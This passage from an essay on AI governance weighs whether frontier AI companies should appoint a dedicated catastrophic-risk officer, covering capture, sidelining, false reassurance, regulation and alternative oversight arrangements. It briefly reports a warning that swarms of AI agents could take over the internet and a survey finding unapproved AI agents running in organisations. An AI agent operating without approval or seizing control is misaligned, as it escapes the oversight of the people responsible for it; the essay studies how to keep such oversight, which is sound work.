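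They also want a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision, because a committee can make it hard to tell who made the decision. For a product launch, that person would normally be the executive who approved it. The record should list the officer who challenged the decision separately, or people may later confuse the two.

There is little direct evidence that one responsible executive does better than several who share the duty. The studies of banks don't compare the two arrangements.

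### Capture, sidelining and blame

An officer may understand a danger and still fail to change any decisions. One reason is capture, in which someone who should be checking an organisation comes to serve its interests instead. To detect it, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. For an officer on the payroll, the answer to both is the company. Their example of capture is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from Enron while signing off its books.

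*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) makes the stronger claim that developers cannot ensure safety by evaluating themselves. It argues that commercial pressure leads them to design tests that confirm a product is ready for launch, instead of tests that would find the most failures.

An officer may improve safety without being able to guarantee it, even though no employment contract can make an insider fully independent. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Insiders can also notice a problem in a model months before outsiders know the model exists. A fixed term, a salary that doesn't depend on launches and protection from dismissal make capture less likely, and outside checks can catch some of the cases that remain.

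Sidelining is harder to notice, because the officer keeps the title while other people make the decisions. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, describes safety governance at OpenAI as still prominent, despite tension with the company's push to deploy products quickly. That fits OpenAI's reorganisations, which moved or ended several safety posts although the company never renounced safety work. An officer is harder to sideline if the company can't release a model without their signature.

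The officer may also be a convenient person to blame. An officer who fears blame may refuse every difficult project, much as surgeons judged by their patients' death rates may refuse to operate on the sickest.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that reviewers judge a decision by how people made it and what they knew at the time. The record would name any executive who overrode a warning, while an outside supervisor would keep the names of those who raised it confidential. Confidentiality would protect a junior engineer better than the officer, since anyone could guess that the officer had objected. The officer would have to rely more on written reasons and protection from dismissal.

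Finding a suitable person may be difficult too. Schuett notes that few candidates seem to know both AI and internal audit, and the same is probably true of AI and risk management. A company may have to hire an AI researcher and teach them risk management, or hire a risk manager and teach them about AI.

### The cost of false reassurance

Appointing an officer could do far more harm by making others complacent than the officer's department costs to run. Suppose that each year an AI company's work causes an expected $50 billion of harm to the world and the department costs $50 million. The department is worth its cost to the world if it reduces the expected harm by 0.1%. But if regulators, investors and the company's own managers become less careful because the officer exists, and this raises the expected harm by 5%, or $2.5 billion, the officer has to reduce it by about 5% to break even.

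Appointing a dedicated officer is likely to make people somewhat less vigilant. Schuett expects that the first frontier AI developer to set up an internal audit function would get most of the public relations benefit. He also reports a concern that being seen to have an audit can matter more to an organisation's legitimacy than the audit's substance. A chief officer for existential risk would attract even more attention. Legislators who heard about the appointment might ask fewer questions, but an appointment does not guarantee safety. Boeing's safety officer had been in the post for three years when a door plug blew out of one of its aircraft.

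A company could avoid false reassurance by appointing nobody, but it would then lose any real protection as well. It would do better to make claims that outsiders can check. Rosenbacke and colleagues set four requirements for a company that says somebody can stop its projects. It should give:

- the name of the person who makes the decision;
- the date on which the arrangement began or will begin;
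- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- an example of a stop that the company has used, or tested under independent observation, or an admission that it has done neither.

An officer who had never stopped anything could pass this test by saying so. A company could also inflate the number by recording trivial objections, and even an accurate number wouldn't prove that the risk had fallen. But the test would make an empty title much easier to recognise. Three of the four people who propose it disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they might gain if companies adopted the test.

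### Harm to outsiders and the need for regulators

Even an honest officer with real power can't make a company pay for the harm it does to other people. Only governments can do that reliably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself and argues that regulation changes what is profitable. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive called for it to slow down.

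Campos and colleagues also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that regulators should in principle decide how much risk the public has to accept, through a democratic process. In American aviation, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the aircraft maker, sets the limit for catastrophic failures at less than one in a billion flight hours.

This is a good argument about who should set the limit, but somebody inside the company still has to notice when the company is about to exceed it. Schuett supports regulation and thinks developers shouldn't "grade their own homework", but also wants them to improve their internal checks before the law requires it.

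Laws also take time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei warned in September that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. His view of governments should be treated with some caution because he runs a company that new laws would restrict. But if he is roughly right about the timing, a law that takes two years to pass would come too late.

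Regulators may also hold back from using some of their powers. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had been concerned about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. It had used many of its powers, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it never used the strongest one.

### Four alternatives

A company could widen its chief risk officer's job, create a committee of executives, or give a board or trust the power to stop work. Governments could also regulate the company. The table compares these options with a dedicated officer.

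| Arrangement | Time for catastrophic risk | Early access to information | Independence from the chief executive | Power to stop work | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated officer | Full time | Good | Partial | If the company grants it | Little |
| CRO with a wider remit | Part of one job | Good, but may lack technical knowledge | Partial | If the company grants it | Little |
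| Committee of executives | Part of several jobs | Very good | Poor | Yes, but members may own the projects | Little |
| Board or trust with stop authority | Part time | Depends on other people's reports | Good, if its members are independent | Yes | Little |
| Outside regulation | Full time for specialist staff | Poor, unless the law gives access | Good | If the law grants it | Binds every company it covers |

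Widening the chief risk officer's remit is the cheapest option. It works best when the organisation faces a long-term danger that it didn't create, or has only a few dangerous projects.

A committee of executives brings together the people who know most. Campos and colleagues recommend that such a committee make decisions about risk and that a chief risk officer challenge it. Without that challenge, a committee is a poor substitute for an officer. If the heads of research, product and sales hold three of five seats and all have launch targets, they can outvote the security chief and the general counsel. G42's committee seems to avoid this problem by leaving out the executives who run research and products.

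A board or trust is better placed than an officer to overrule the chief executive, but it needs someone to tell it when to act. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, yet critics found no public evidence that it had dedicated staff to look for problems.

Outside regulation is the only option that directly restrains competitors, though a national law may not reach a company abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor that could start work before new laws pass. A team inside each frontier AI company would have the same access as employees but would not report to the chief executive, and the companies would pay for it through a shared fund. The team could stop the company from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of ability, or letting AI agents operate outside a restricted environment.

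The companies could set this up by contract. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks did something similar through their clearing house, which examined members when rumours spread and could suspend or expel them. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators permanent employee-level access. But as of October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues knew of no frontier AI company that had described who outside it could stop anything. They expect that a contract would eventually need a law behind it, because a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work abroad.

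Most of these arrangements work better together. An officer can give the board early information, the board can protect the officer from the chief executive, and a regulator can prevent careful companies from losing out to careless ones. But a dedicated officer and a chief risk officer with a wider remit would largely duplicate each other, so a company should choose one or write down what each is responsible for.

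When several people check a project, each may assume that another will act. A company can prevent this by deciding in advance who handles a dispute, in what order, and how long each has. For example, the officer and the head of research might have two days to settle it. If they failed, the board would have another five days, and then the dispute would go to the outside supervisor. The project would stay on hold throughout.

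A frontier AI company should have at least a dedicated officer and a board committee that can stop work, and should accept an outside supervisor when one exists. A committee of executives would be useful but less important.

### Which organisations the argument fits

The four organisations discussed earlier differ in which premises they meet.

| Premise | Frontier AI company | Maker of DNA to order | Bank preparing for quantum code-breaking | Retailer that buys AI tools |
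|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its decisions affect catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, when it checks orders | Barely, since it can protect only its own records | No |
| Existing staff leave part of that risk unmanaged | Probably | Yes, if nobody has the job | Only if its planning is too short-term | No such risk to manage |
| One senior person would do better | Probably | Yes | Yes, but the CRO can be that person | Not needed |
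| That person could change decisions | Only with good access and formal power | Yes, if the chief executive agrees | Yes | Yes, but little needs changing |
| A separate post is worth its cost | Probably, if outsiders can check its results | Yes, if it stays small | No | No |

The argument mostly succeeds for the DNA company, but competition matters there too, because a customer it refuses might go to a supplier that doesn't check orders. The officer can keep the company from contributing to a pandemic, but only regulation or an industry agreement can make every supplier check.

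The retailer may still manage its AI badly. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a finding that fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small firms, actively monitor their AI systems for accuracy, changes in performance and misuse. In another survey, 82% of organisations had found AI agents running that nobody had approved, though Rosenbacke and colleagues treat that survey as rough because a seller of control tools paid for it.

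These are ordinary management problems. An IT manager could keep a register of agents and give each one an owner, a one-line purpose, limited permissions and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. A hospital that uses AI for diagnosis needs more, because mistakes could kill patients. It should name a doctor who can overrule the system and should count how often this happens, but that doctor doesn't need expertise in existential risk.

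The argument for a dedicated officer at a frontier AI company has two doubtful premises: that the officer can change decisions, and that the benefits of the post outweigh the false reassurance it gives. Both depend heavily on the board. If the directors wouldn't let the officer delay a profitable model, they shouldn't create the post, because the title would reassure people without protecting them.
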